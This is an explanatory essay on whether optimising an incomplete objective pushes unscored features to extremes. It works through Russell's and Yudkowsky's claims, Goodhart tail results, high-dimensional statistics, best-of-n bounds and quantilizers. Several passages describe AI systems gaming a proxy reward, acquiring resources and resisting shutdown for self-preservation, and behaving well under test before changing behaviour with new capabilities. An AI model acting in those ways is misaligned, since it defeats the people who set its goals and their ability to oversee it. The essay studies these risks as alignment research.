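# Selection in high-dimensional option spaces and extreme values on dimensions the score ignores

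## The claim that optimisation drives ignored features to extremes

Optimisation means choosing the option that scores best on some measure. The measure rarely covers everything about an option. A town that chooses a bridge by price alone, for example, ignores how it looks and how loudly it hums in the wind. Several writers on the risks of artificial intelligence hold that the chosen option tends to be extreme on the features the measure leaves out. If they are right, an incomplete goal becomes more dangerous the better a machine pursues it, since people care about some of what the goal omits.

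### Russell's sentence

The best-known statement of the claim is a sentence by the computer scientist Stuart Russell in *Of myths and moonshine* (2014). The piece was one of the replies to Jaron Lanier's talk *The Myth Of AI* (2014), published on Edge.org, which treated the fear of machines taking over as a mythology. Russell wrote that a system optimising a function of n variables, when its objective depends on only k of them, "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable.

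*Stuart Russell's description of AI risk*, by the research group AI Impacts, quotes the steps that lead up to the sentence about n and k. Russell is worried about machines' ability to make high-quality decisions, where quality means the expected utility of the outcome, and not about machines becoming conscious. The first problem he names is that the utility function may not match human values, which are very hard to pin down. The second is that any sufficiently capable system will prefer to keep existing and to acquire physical and computational resources, because both help with the assigned task. The sentence about n and k explains why even a modest mismatch of values might matter, since the machine can push what the objective omits to extreme values.

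Russell compares this to the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas. Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold. His wish leaves out food, and his supply of edible food falls to zero.

Russell wrote only that optimisation "often" drives ignored features to extremes, and he offered no proof. The post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* says the claim is not immediately obvious. It considers the claim likely when the objective pushes the k variables it depends on to values that would not arise naturally, and less clear when those variables need only reach plausible values. Researchers have since proved versions of the claim for agents that divide up scarce resources.

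### Edge instantiation

In *Edge instantiation* (2016), the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem Russell had described. He hypothesised that for most goals people might write down or teach, the highest-scoring solution lies at an edge of the solution space and looks to people like a "weird extreme" of what they asked for, or like no instance of it at all.

His first example concerns Bill Hibbard's proposal to give AI systems the goal of making humans smile and train them to recognise smiles from pictures. Yudkowsky replied that a powerful enough system would fill the reachable universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. A fixed stock of matter yields the most faces when each is as small as the definition of a face permits. A face one ten-millionth as wide needs 10⁻²¹ as much material, so the same stock yields 10²¹ times as many. Size is not part of the goal, but it goes to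 its minimum because the limited stock of matter links it to the number of faces, which is part of the goal. A link of this kind, through constraints or causes, is a *coupling*.

Yudkowsky's point is that maximisation pushes the choice in a particular direction, which ambiguity alone would not do. If "smile" merely covered many kinds of object and the machine picked one at random, the pick might surprise people, but not in any consistent direction.

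In the second example, someone tells a machine to fill a cauldron with about four buckets of water, and the machine floods the workplace. Perhaps its goal rises with the amount of water touching the inside of the cauldron, so that 4,000 buckets score higher than four. The machine drives the quantity in its goal to an extreme and damages something the goal omits, the dry floor. Yudkowsky then tries repairs. The owner forbids the machine to move more than 50 kilograms of material, and it builds other machines to carry the water. The owner switches to a goal worth 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets and 0 otherwise, and the machine uses many helpers to keep refilling it, because this raises the probability of success from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. The second repair caps the goal, but the machine can still maximise the probability of reaching the cap.

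The hypothesis rests on two assumptions that Yudkowsky states explicitly: that a maximiser does not automatically pursue what people meant, and that human values are complicated. If those values were simple enough to write down in full, the extreme solution would be the one people wanted. He sees three possible ways to avoid the problem: goals that cover everything people value, machines that optimise only to a limited degree, and machines that avoid large effects on the world. In 2016 he regarded all three as unsolved.

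### Options, scores and two kinds of search

An *option* is anything that can be chosen, such as a plan, a design, a policy or a text. A list of d numbers describes it, one for each feature, or *dimension*. A plan for a factory might list daily output, electricity use, noise at the fence and shift length, so that d = 4. The *score* is the number that the chooser tries to make large. A manager who ranks plans by output alone uses a score that depends on one dimension and leaves the other three *unscored*. *True value* is how good an option is by the standards of the people who set the score. A score that stands in for true value is also called a *proxy*.

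The *base distribution* is the probability distribution that candidates are drawn from before any selection. For the factory, it might describe the plans that the firm's engineers usually draw up, and for a language model, the texts it writes before anyone trains it on a score.

Selection methods range from *best-of-n selection*, which draws n candidates at random from the base distribution and keeps the one with the highest score, to *exact optimisation*, which finds the highest-scoring option in the whole *feasible set*. The feasible set contains every option the constraints allow, however rarely the base distribution would produce it. Russell's and Yudkowsky's examples all describe something close to exact optimisation. For example, sampling ordinary ways of cheering people up would not produce molecular smiley faces.

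### The bounded-search objection

Critics can base an objection on the difference between the two kinds of search. Every real system examines a limited number of options, so it may never find the strange extremes that cause problems.

Suppose one candidate in 10¹² is a disaster with a superb score. Best-of-n selection with a million draws has about a one-in-a-million chance of drawing such a candidate, and an even chance requires about 700 billion draws. The best score also rises slowly with the number of draws. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 10,000 draws is on average 3.9 standard deviations above the mean, and taking a hundred times as many draws raises that to 4.9.

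A second version of the objection, made in a comment under *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concerns an agent that grades plans and knows its grader is fallible. The agent can foresee that generating every possible plan and taking the top-graded one will turn up a plan that the grader wrongly rates highly, so by its own judgement it has a reason to search in some other way.

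Yudkowsky accepts part of this, calling the problem "much less severe" for machines that are not advanced. But he warns that a machine with few strategies may make people smile in the ordinary way and pass every test, then change its behaviour once it gains new strategies, even though its goal has not changed.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) formalise this dependence on capability in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Their agent knows its environment and exactly maximises a proxy that carries limited information about true value. Under their conditions, simple or random behaviour is safe. For example, a humanoid robot running an untrained neural network falls over and lies there. By contrast, a superintelligent robot that maximises the output of an equally untrained network would rearrange the world to increase that output. They also prove a result they call Goldilocks'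 law. Under a mild condition, some proxy combined with some restrained level of optimisation does better than the starting point, however little information people convey about their values. The model assumes that the true values of different outcomes, or of different clusters of outcomes, are independent of one another. This is a strong assumption, because it means the agent can't use the value of one to predict the value of another, and people can usually generalise better than that.

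The sampling arithmetic understates what a guided search can do. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ran a 1,000-step search for short texts that a reward model would rate highly. A reward model is a network trained to predict human approval, and developers use its output as the score when they train language models. The language model Llama 2-chat would write the best text the search found with a probability of about 10⁻⁵⁸², so no feasible amount of sampling would have produced it. In this case, though, the text's reward was an unremarkable 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the model's ordinary output.

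For language models, the worry is now about something milder than molecular smiley faces. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a high proxy reward correlates with real quality early in training. Strong optimisation then pushes the model towards outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data. For those outputs, a high reward no longer reliably indicates quality, and the score depends mostly on superficial marks of quality.

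### Why tails entered the debate

One line of work studies how much selection is too much, using a model without dimensions. The model treats the score as true value plus an error and assumes the two are independent, so that knowing an option's true value reveals nothing about its error. How much true value remains among options with very high scores then depends on the *tail* of the error, meaning how fast the probability of an error shrinks as its size grows.

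A *light tail* shrinks at least as fast as some exponential curve. Adult heights have a light tail, and nobody is three times as tall as the average. A *heavy tail* shrinks more slowly than every exponential, so very large values turn up fairly often, as with personal fortunes. In symbols, an error X has a heavy tail if e^(tx) · P(X > x) grows without limit as x grows, for every positive t. The normal distribution, or bell curve, has a light tail, while power laws and the log-normal distribution have heavy ones.

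Kwa and colleagues proved a result for each case. Suppose people keep only the options that score above a threshold, and then raise that threshold without limit.

- If the error has a heavy tail, and the tail of true value is sufficiently lighter, the average true value of the surviving options falls back to the average of the whole unselected population. The selection achieves nothing.
- If the error has a tail that shrinks faster than any exponential, and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the survivors grows without limit.

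(The theorems add some technical conditions on the regularity of the tails.)

The most likely way to reach a high total depends on how quickly the densities of true value and error fall. If both follow standard bell curves and must total 8, an even split of 4 and 4 is about nine million times as likely as 0 and 8, because a bell curve's density falls by a larger factor with each further step from the centre. High scorers therefore have a good deal of both. If both densities instead fall as e^(−√x), a heavy-tailed case that the post *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* discusses, and the total must be 100, then 0 and 100 is about 63 times as likely as 50 and 50. A high total then almost always comes from one very large component, which is nearly always the error if the error has the heavier tail.

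The table works through this for a true value that follows a standard bell curve, with an average of 0. In one column, the error also follows a standard bell curve. In the other, it follows a power law and exceeds x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1. The power-law error has the smaller variance, 0.75 against 1.

| Share of options kept | Average true value, bell-curve error | Average true value, power-law error |
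|---|---|---|
| 1 in 36 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 940 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| 1 in a million | 3.5 | 0.03 |

Mild selection helps in both columns. After that the bell-curve column keeps rising, while the other sinks back towards zero.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, reached a similar conclusion by tracking the correlation between score and true value among the top scorers. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They distinguish a weak version, in which further selection is useless, from a strong version, in which it does harm. With bell-curve error, the correlation fades extremely slowly. With power-law error and a true value confined between 0 and 1, it turns negative, because the larger the error an option needs to clear the bar, the further it overshoots on average. Under the power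 law in the table, an error that has to exceed 10 exceeds it by 5 on average, and one that has to exceed 9 exceeds it by 4.5. Worse options need larger errors to clear the bar, so those that do clear it have higher scores on average.

The limit on useful selection depends heavily on how the score's errors are distributed. If a score has a 0.99 correlation with true value across the whole population and its errors follow a power law, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's rule of thumb is to keep no less than the top 14 per cent. If the errors follow a bell curve, their formula puts the limit near the top 2 in 100 billion. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) restates the finding for general-purpose AI and adds a benign case, in which true value has a heavier tail than the errors and optimisation remains useful.

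These results are narrower than the word "catastrophic" in some of the titles suggests. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* shows that selecting on true value plus an independent error never does worse on average than picking at random. The touch that gave Midas gold also ruined his food, so his error was not independent of what he valued, and he ended up worse off. Kwa and colleagues themselves say that the independence assumption seems not to hold in practice. Without it, the guarantee no longer applies. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero at every level of true value, yet selection drives true value down without limit. That construction also relies on heavy tails, since the error's tail is thickest where true value is lowest.

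Whether real scores have heavy-tailed errors is an empirical question. Kwa and colleagues examined the rewards that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts. The rewards for 16,000 texts from a chat model roughly followed a bell curve. Those for random strings of tokens looked light-tailed under one model and somewhat ambiguous under the other. Kwa and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors are light-tailed too, though they expect that future sources of reward may differ. El-Mhamdi and Hoang are more concerned, because algorithms that change their own surroundings create feedback loops, which can generate power laws. In their toy simulation of a recommender system, the highest-scoring of 100,000 algorithms had a true value of 986, while the best available had a true value of 56,539. The algorithms differed in only one number, so the failure did not depend on having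 many dimensions.

Russell's sentence, by contrast, is about dimensions, n of them with only k in the objective, and it does not mention tails. If the errors of real scores have light tails, the independent-error model gives little cause for alarm, and any reason for worry has to come from elsewhere. Is the large number of dimensions such a reason, even without heavy tails?

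## What counts as extreme when every option has many features

With enough dimensions, almost every option is extreme in some sense, including options that nobody selected. An option described by 1,000 numbers has 1,000 chances of an unusual value. To find out how selection affects ignored features, we therefore first need to know how extreme a random option already is, which depends on how we define "extreme".

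### Five meanings of the word

A value is *at a limit* when the constraints allow nothing higher or nothing lower. A motorway petrol station that is open 24 hours a day is at the limit for opening hours, but that is not unusual, because most motorway petrol stations are.

A value can be *far out*, meaning the base distribution rarely produces it. A man 2.10 metres tall is far out among men, though not at a limit, since taller men exist. Here, "far out" means at least three standard deviations from the average, in either direction. On a bell curve, 0.27 per cent of values are that far from the average, or about 1 in 370.

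An option is *far out somewhere* if it has an extreme value on at least one of its dimensions. This is a much weaker condition than having an extreme value on a dimension chosen in advance. Someone who knew a thousand facts about each of their neighbours would find something remarkable about nearly all of them.

An option can be unusual as a whole even if none of its individual values is unusual. In a 2017 case study for the statistical software Stan, Bob Carpenter considers 100 attempts, each with an 80 per cent chance of success. Success is the normal result of each attempt, so 100 successes in a row is the most likely single sequence. But its probability is only about 2 in 10 billion, and 999,999 of every million sequences contain between 59 and 97 successes.

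Finally, an option can be *bad*, which depends on what people want, not on statistics. In *Typical Yet Unlikely and Normally Abnormal*, Vowels (2022) gives the example of a manufacturer whose parts each deviate slightly from the design in different ways. A part that is average on every measurement is a statistical outlier, but it is exactly what the manufacturer wants. Conversely, in an old town where most houses have lead pipes, a house with lead pipes is statistically ordinary, but its water is bad.

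Russell's "extreme values" are values at a limit, or far from typical, on dimensions that the objective omits. Yudkowsky's "weird extreme" is closer to an option that is unusual as a whole. Both writers want to conclude that the result may be bad. In the story of Midas these meanings coincide, because a food supply of zero is at a limit, far from typical, and fatal. When options have many dimensions, proving that they are extreme in one sense does not necessarily prove that they are extreme in another, or that they are bad.

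### How odd a random candidate is

Suppose each option has 1,000 independent dimensions, each following a standard bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The chance that a value is far out, meaning more than 3 standard deviations from the average, is 0.0027, so a random option has on average 1,000 × 0.0027 = 2.7 far-out values. The chance that it has none is 0.9973¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 7 per cent. So about 93 per cent of options are far out on at least one dimension before any selection. An option's largest deviation is typically about 3.4 standard deviations.

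| Dimensions | Average number of far-out values | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0027 | 0.27% |
| 10 | 0.027 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 0.27 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 93% |
| 10,000 | 27 | over 99.99% |

Far-out values occur here without heavy tails, since bell curves have light ones, but how they are spread across candidates depends on whether the dimensions are independent. Suppose every pair of the 1,000 dimensions has a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because all of them partly reflect the size of the project. The average number of far-out values per candidate is still 2.7, because correlation doesn't change the distribution of any single dimension. But the far-out values now cluster in fewer candidates, and the chance that a candidate has at least one drops from 93 per cent to about a third.

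Neuropsychologists meet this baseline when they give a patient a battery of tests, because some healthy people also get scores low enough to suggest impairment. In *Cognitive Impairment in Late-Life Depression*, 17.6 per cent of healthy older people scored at or below the fifth percentile on at least one memory test, 16.5 per cent on at least one test of executive function (planning and self-control) and 9.5 per cent on at least one test of processing speed. Children in the general population also frequently get one or more low scores, according to *Cognitive weaknesses or impairments on the NIH toolbox cognition battery*. An isolated low score therefore means little by itself, so neuropsychologists count a patient's low scores and compare the count with what healthy people get on the same battery. *Considering the base rates of low performance in cognitively healthy older adults* supplies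 figures for this comparison for a set of tests used in diagnosing Alzheimer's disease.

The baseline also fits the everyday experience that most ordinary plans are not disasters. Nearly every plan is far out on some dimension, but usually on one that nobody minds. If people care strongly about only five of the 1,000 dimensions, a random candidate is far out on at least one of those five about 1.3 per cent of the time. If they care strongly about 100, the figure is 24 per cent, which would be harder to overlook.

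### The missing average man

If nearly everyone is unusual on some dimension, people who are average on all of them must be rare. In *The "Average Man"?* (1952), Gilbert Daniels looked for such people among 4,063 US Air Force flying personnel. He chose ten measurements useful for designing clothes, including height, chest circumference and sleeve length. He counted a man as average on a measurement if it was within 0.3 standard deviations of the mean, and he widened the limits slightly because the data were recorded in whole centimetres. On most individual measurements, about a quarter of the men were average.

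Daniels applied the ten criteria one after another. Of the 4,063 men, 1,055 were of average height, and 302 of those also had an average chest. The next seven measurements cut the group to 143, 73, 28, 12, 6, 3 and 2. Neither of the last two men was average in crotch length, the tenth measurement.

Retellings often change the flying personnel to pilots and the clothing measurements to cockpit dimensions, although Daniels did write that cockpit measurements would have given much the same result. Vowels reports that no man fell within 30 per cent of the average on all ten measurements, a far looser criterion than the one Daniels used. For height, 30 per cent either way would run from 123 to 228 centimetres and include practically every adult, whereas Daniels's band ran from 173.95 to 177.95.

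If his ten measurements were unrelated, the share of men who passed all ten would be the product of the shares who passed each one, about 2.8 in a million, and a group of 4,063 would be expected to contain 0.01 average men. Six men would have passed the first five measurements, but 28 did. Tall men tend to have long sleeves, so someone who passes one criterion is more likely to pass the next, which slowed the elimination but did not stop it.

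Pettys-Baker, Smith and colleagues (2022) repeated the study in *A Contemporary Investigation into Anthropometric Dimensions and Applications for Design*, using a slightly wider band of 0.35 standard deviations, and got a similar result. Three of 6,068 US Army personnel and none of 2,391 civilians were average on all ten measurements.

The study shows that being average on every measurement is unusual. It does not show that everyone has an extreme feature, because a man can fall outside the middle quarter on a measurement without being far from average. Daniels also examined 100 measurements of one of the two men who had lasted nine rounds, the two nearest to average in the whole group. Even this man was noticeably small or large on more than a third of them, with 29 below the middle 40 per cent of the population and 9 above it.

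### The thin shell

With 1,000 dimensions, practically no option is close to the average overall. An option's distance from the average is the square root of the sum of its 1,000 squared coordinates. Each square is 1 on average, so the sum is about 1,000, with a standard deviation of √2,000, or about 45. The distance is then about 31.6, with a standard deviation of about 0.7. Nearly every option therefore lies in a thin shell, at almost the same distance from the average.

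Wegner (2021), in *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data*, drew 100 random points in 1,000 dimensions and found that their average distance from the origin was 31.61. He also proves that the variance of this distance never exceeds 2 in any number of dimensions. The points therefore lie in a shell that moves outwards as dimensions are added but doesn't get thicker.

A perfectly average option would be very unusual, because its distance from the average is zero, about 45 standard deviations below the usual distance. The chance that a random candidate falls within 15.8 of the average, half the usual distance, is below 10⁻¹³⁸.

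With 1,000 bell-curve features, options typically lie far from the center, even though density is highest there, because the region near the center has very little volume. The probability of landing in a thin layer at distance r from the center is the layer's density times its volume. The density is proportional to e^(−r²/2), while the volume is proportional to r⁹⁹⁹, so doubling the distance multiplies the volume by about 10³⁰⁰. The product of density and volume is largest when r² = 999, or r ≈ 31.6.

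A typical candidate has about 2.7 far-out values, which contribute only about 3 per cent of its squared distance from the average option. The rest comes from hundreds of coordinates that are each off by roughly one standard deviation. A candidate can therefore be a long way from the average option without being far out on any dimension.

The shell is an example of *concentration of measure*: in many dimensions, any quantity that varies smoothly over the options is almost constant across nearly all of them. (The same fact determines how close most options lie to rare sets, which matters for a score's errors.)

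Correlation makes the shell thicker. If every pair of the 1,000 dimensions has a correlation of 0.5, most candidates lie between about 22 and 50 from the average, but the middle is as empty as before. Real data behave similarly. Vowels used 6,811 people's answers to 58 survey questions on politics and values. Many of the answers were correlated and some were far from bell-shaped, but the typical distance from the average respondent still grew roughly as the square root of the number of questions. That distance was slightly smaller and more variable than independent bell curves would give.

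A search for outliers that looks only for options far from the average would therefore miss options that are unusually close to it. Social scientists usually use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a point lies from the average after allowing for correlations, and flag points that are too far away. Vowels drew 1,400 points in 20 dimensions and placed 15 of them very close to the average, where random points almost never fall. The Mahalanobis method missed all 15, but an alternative based on *typicality*, which tests whether a point is about as probable as random draws usually are, caught them all.

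### Every candidate is a corner of the sample

Yudkowsky's hypothesis puts the highest-scoring option at an edge of the solution space. But when options have many features, being at the edge doesn't set an option apart from the rest of a random sample. The *convex hull* of a set of candidates is the region filled by all their weighted averages. For pins stuck in a board, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. A few pins are corners of the band and most lie inside it. In 200 dimensions, however, a billion random candidates will almost certainly all be corners of the hull.

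A candidate is a corner if it beats all the others on some *linear score*, which multiplies each coordinate by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For candidate i, the proof uses i's own coordinates, the list xᵢ, as the weights, so the score measures similarity to i. Candidate i gets |xᵢ|², its squared distance from the average, which is around 200 when d = 200. Another candidate j gets xᵢ·xⱼ, the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. So i scores highest unless some j has xᵢ·xⱼ of at least |xᵢ|².

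For a given i, the score of a random j follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of |xᵢ|, about 14. To score at least as high as i, j must therefore land about 14 standard deviations above the average. The chance of landing at least t standard deviations above the average is at most ½e^(−t²/2). Here t² is the sum of i's d squared coordinates, so e^(−t²/2) is a product of d independent factors that each average 1/√2. The chance for one pair is therefore at most ½ · 2^(−d/2).

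With d = 200, that is 4 × 10⁻³¹. A billion candidates form about 10¹⁸ ordered pairs, so the chance that any candidate fails to rank first on its own score is below one in a trillion. Someone could therefore pick one of the billion at random and then truthfully present it as the best on some score.

Mathematicians have known versions of this result for decades. Imre Bárány and Zoltán Füredi showed in 1988 that the turning point for points drawn uniformly from a d-dimensional ball is near 2^(d/2) points. With far fewer, all of them are almost certainly corners, and with far more, some are not. In 100 dimensions the turning point is about 10¹⁵. Gorban and Tyukin (2017), in *Stochastic Separation Theorems*, gave explicit bounds for finite samples. They showed that 2.7 million points drawn uniformly from a ball in 100 dimensions are all corners with a probability above 99 per cent. They wanted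 to use the result to correct AI systems. If a simple linear rule can separate any one case from millions of others, engineers can correct a single mistake without disturbing what the system already does well. *General stochastic separation theorems with optimal bounds* (2020) covers more distributions, including those whose densities fall off at least as fast as some bell curve, and the permitted number of points still grows exponentially with the dimension.

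Real images show the same pattern. Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021), in *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, asked how often a new image falls inside the convex hull of the images a network has trained on. They described about a million training images from the ImageNet collection by features from a trained network. With ten of those features, 90 per cent of new images fell inside the hull. The share was 26 per cent with 20 features and 1 per cent with 30, although the network has 512. (They also restate Bárány and Füredi's theorem, but as a result about one new point, when the original concerns all the points at once.)

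The number of dimensions an option has depends partly on how people describe it, and so does whether it counts as a corner. Each point on a circle can be identified by one number, its angle, yet every point is a corner of the circle's hull. Balestriero and colleagues found that how often new samples fall outside the hull depends on the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains the data, not on how few numbers can identify a point. Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied by compressing the activity in a network's last hidden layer into a small number of coordinates, and found that most new samples then lay inside the hull. The two results are compatible because the same image can be a corner under one description and an interior point under another.

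A corner of the sample is also different from a corner of the feasible set. The bell-curve model puts no limits on any dimension, so its feasible set has no corners, even though every candidate is a corner of the sample.

### What selection would have to add

A plan drawn at random is thus probably extreme on at least one feature, far from the average plan, and at the edge of its sample. Finding these properties in an optimised plan does not support Russell's claim, because the plan would probably have had them without any optimisation. High dimension alone does not answer the question that heavy tails left open. The claim has to be about how a selected option differs from options drawn at random from the same base distribution.

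A high-scoring plan may differ from a random candidate in how many far-out values it has. Three among 1,000 unscored dimensions is what chance would produce, but a random candidate has eight or more only about once in 150 times.

The danger depends more on the size and place of the deviations than on their number. A random candidate's largest deviation is about 3.4 standard deviations. The base distribution produces deviations of that size all the time, and people have mostly learned to cope with them. Neither is true of Yudkowsky's molecular smiley faces. Random deviations also fall on important dimensions no more often than on trivial ones. Selection would be dangerous if it pushed a dimension people care about much further than chance does, or if it reliably pushed one as far as chance does once in 370 times. A count of extreme values could miss this completely, because an extreme value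 for the food supply would add only one to the total across 1,000 dimensions.

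## What best-of-n selection does to the dimensions it ignores

Best-of-n selection can push an ignored dimension further than chance would, but only if that dimension is statistically related to the score. Suppose a firm's engineers draft a billion factory plans and the manager keeps the one with the highest output. If roof colour is independent of output, choosing by output is equivalent to choosing a roof at random, so the winning plan is as likely as any other to have a red roof. This is true for distributions of any shape, including heavy-tailed ones. If the score is independent of all 1,000 unscored dimensions taken together, the winner has 2.7 far-out values on average, the same as a plan picked at random.

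### When an ignored dimension is correlated with the score

Few features of a real plan are completely unrelated to its output. Let s be the score and x an ignored dimension, both following standard bell curves, with a correlation of r between them. If the two are jointly normal, meaning that every weighted sum of them also follows a bell curve, then

x = r·s + √(1 − r²)·e

where e follows a standard bell curve and is independent of s. The choice depends only on s, so it raises s and leaves e alone. The average of x therefore moves by r times the rise in the score. It makes no difference whether x affects s, s affects x, or something else affects both. Statisticians call the winner's value of x a *concomitant*. David and Galambos worked out its average and variance, and *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics* (2020) puts their formulas to use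 in a fast search algorithm.

If scores follow a standard bell curve, the highest of n draws averages about (0.2069 · ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴ standard deviations above the mean, according to a formula fitted in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024). This gives 5.7 for 100 million draws, the largest number the paper covered. Extending the formula to a billion draws gives 6.1, the same figure as a different approximation in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (Cook, 2026).

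If r = 0.1, keeping the best of a billion candidates moves the ignored dimension by about 0.6 standard deviations, which would be roughly four centimetres for the height of adult men. The variance of x falls only from 1 to 0.99. The table shows the results for other correlations.

| Correlation with the score | Average shift, best of a billion | Chance that the dimension is far out |
|---|---|---|
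| 0 | 0 | 0.27% |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.27% |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8% |
| 0.3 | 1.8 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 3.0 | 52% |
| 0.9 | 5.5 | nearly 100% |

Russell's claim holds for bell curves, then, if the ignored dimension's correlation with the score is about 0.5 or more. With a correlation of 0.1, the effect is modest. More searching increases the effect only a little, because the top score rises slowly with the number of draws.

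### Why selection multiplies probabilities by at most n

Best-of-n selection multiplies the probability of any property by at most n. This limit is cruder than the one for bell curves, but it holds for every distribution. For example, the winning plan can have a red roof only if at least one of the n candidates has one. If a random candidate has a red roof with probability p, the chance that at least one of n candidates has one is at most n·p, so the winner's chance is also at most n·p.

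Most properties gain much less than that. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact probability that an option wins when no two options have the same score. Let p be the option's probability in the base distribution and a the total probability of the options that score lower. The option wins if none of the n draws scores higher and at least one draw is the option itself, which happens with probability (a + p)ⁿ − aⁿ. This is close to n·p only for a rare option near the top of the ranking. If a model has two equally likely outputs, selection raises the probability of the better one from 1/2 to 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is always less than double.

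When the ignored dimensions are normally distributed, the factor-n limit makes very large deviations extremely unlikely. A normally distributed value falls more than 10 standard deviations from its mean with probability 1.5 × 10⁻²³. If the best of a billion options is selected, the chance that it lies that far out on any of 1,000 such dimensions is still below one in 60 billion. This holds for any score, even one designed to produce extremes. The limit allows much larger deviations when the distribution has heavy tails. For example, if values exceed x with probability 1/x³, the largest of a billion draws is typically about 1,000.

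The limit is uninformative for milder extremes. One value in 370 is that extreme before selection, so the limit reaches 100 per cent at n = 370.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor used the same limit as a safety guarantee. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an agent she calls a *quantilizer*. The agent ranks the actions in a base distribution by expected utility, then picks one at random from the top fraction q. The base distribution might weight actions by how likely a person is to take them.

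With q = 0.1, every action in the top tenth becomes ten times as probable and the rest become impossible. Suppose each action also causes some harm that the utility function leaves out, and that this harm is never negative. The average harm can then rise at most tenfold, or a hundredfold with q = 0.01. If engineers' ordinary plans cause an average of one injury a year, plans from the top 1 per cent cause an average of at most 100. This limit holds even if nobody knows in advance what the harm is. Taylor also proved that no other strategy with this guarantee achieves a higher expected utility.

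The guarantee depends on the base distribution, and a limit of a hundred injuries a year is still worrying. MIRI mentions two further weaknesses. First, ordinary actions may tend to have very high or very low expected utility. Large harms and large benefits may then cancel out in the base distribution, and selection can multiply the harms without multiplying the benefits. Second, the effect of selection compounds over repeated decisions. A 0.1-quantilizer that makes nine decisions in a row can multiply the probability of a particular sequence of actions by 10⁹, the same factor as a single choice among a billion candidates.

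### Measuring selection by divergence

The factor n describes the worst case for a single property. Researchers measure how much selection changes the whole distribution with the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*. This is the average natural logarithm of the factor by which selection multiplies an option's probability, weighted by how often selection produces that option, and its unit is the nat. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 multiplies the probability of everything it might pick by ten, so its divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

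For best-of-n selection, let u be the share of the base distribution that the winner outscores. All n draws fall below a given level u with probability uⁿ, so selection multiplies the density at u by n·uⁿ⁻¹. The logarithm of that factor is ln n + (n − 1)·ln u. Since ln u averages −1/n for the winner, the divergence is

ln n − (n − 1)/n

which is 19.7 nats for a billion draws.

Researchers long treated this formula as exact, according to *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025). Its derivation assumes a continuous score without ties, but language models choose from a finite set of texts. Beirami and colleagues proved that for finite sets the formula is an upper bound on the divergence. In their example with two outputs, the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. Mroueh proved the bound under weaker assumptions that also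 cover continuous outputs in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024).

The divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so optimising hard by sampling takes a very large number of draws. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* reports that in the company's early experiments, reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce outputs that score highly, typically reached a divergence of about 10 nats before true performance began to fall. Best-of-n selection would need about 60,000 draws to reach the same divergence.

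### A shared budget for shifts

The limits so far apply to one property at a time, or to the distribution as a whole. When many dimensions are independent of one another, a stricter limit applies to all their shifts together.

Suppose the ignored dimensions are independent standard bell curves, and selection moves their averages by m₁, m₂ and so on up to m_d. Let M be the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. Now combine the dimensions into a single number for each candidate:

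w = (m₁x₁ + m₂x₂ + … + m_d x_d) / M

Among unselected candidates, w follows a standard bell curve. The winner's w averages M. Since the winner is one of the n candidates, its w can't be higher than the highest w among them, which averages 6.1 when n is a billion. M is then at most 6.1, and the squared shifts add up to at most 37. For any n, the highest of n standard bell-curve draws averages at most √(2 ln n) (*How much does your data exploration overfit?*, 2015), so the squared shifts add up to at most 2 ln n.

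The dimensions share this budget no matter how the score depends on them. A billion-fold search can move one dimension by about 6, or each of 1,000 dimensions by about 0.2, but it cannot move all 1,000 by 6. The table shows the jointly normal case with the whole budget shared equally among the dimensions.

| Dimensions sharing the budget | Shift of each | Far-out values before selection | Far-out values after selection |
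|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.1 | 0.0027 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 0.027 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.8 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.06 | 27 | 27.5 |

With 1,000 or more dimensions, spreading the budget evenly adds only about half an extreme value to a plan's total, on average. Nobody could detect that increase in a single plan, because the plan would have had several extreme values anyway.

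The squared correlations between a score and a set of independent dimensions cannot add up to more than 1, so a score can have a correlation of 0.5 with at most four of them, or of 0.1 with at most 100. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of 10,000 independent dimensions, and people care about another weighted sum whose weights are random. The correlation between the two is typically around 1/√10,000, or 0.01. Picking the highest-scoring of a billion candidates then moves what people care about by about 0.06 standard deviations, and is as likely to worsen it as to improve it. Having many dimensions weakens the effect here, although it sounds like the source of the danger in Russell's sentence.

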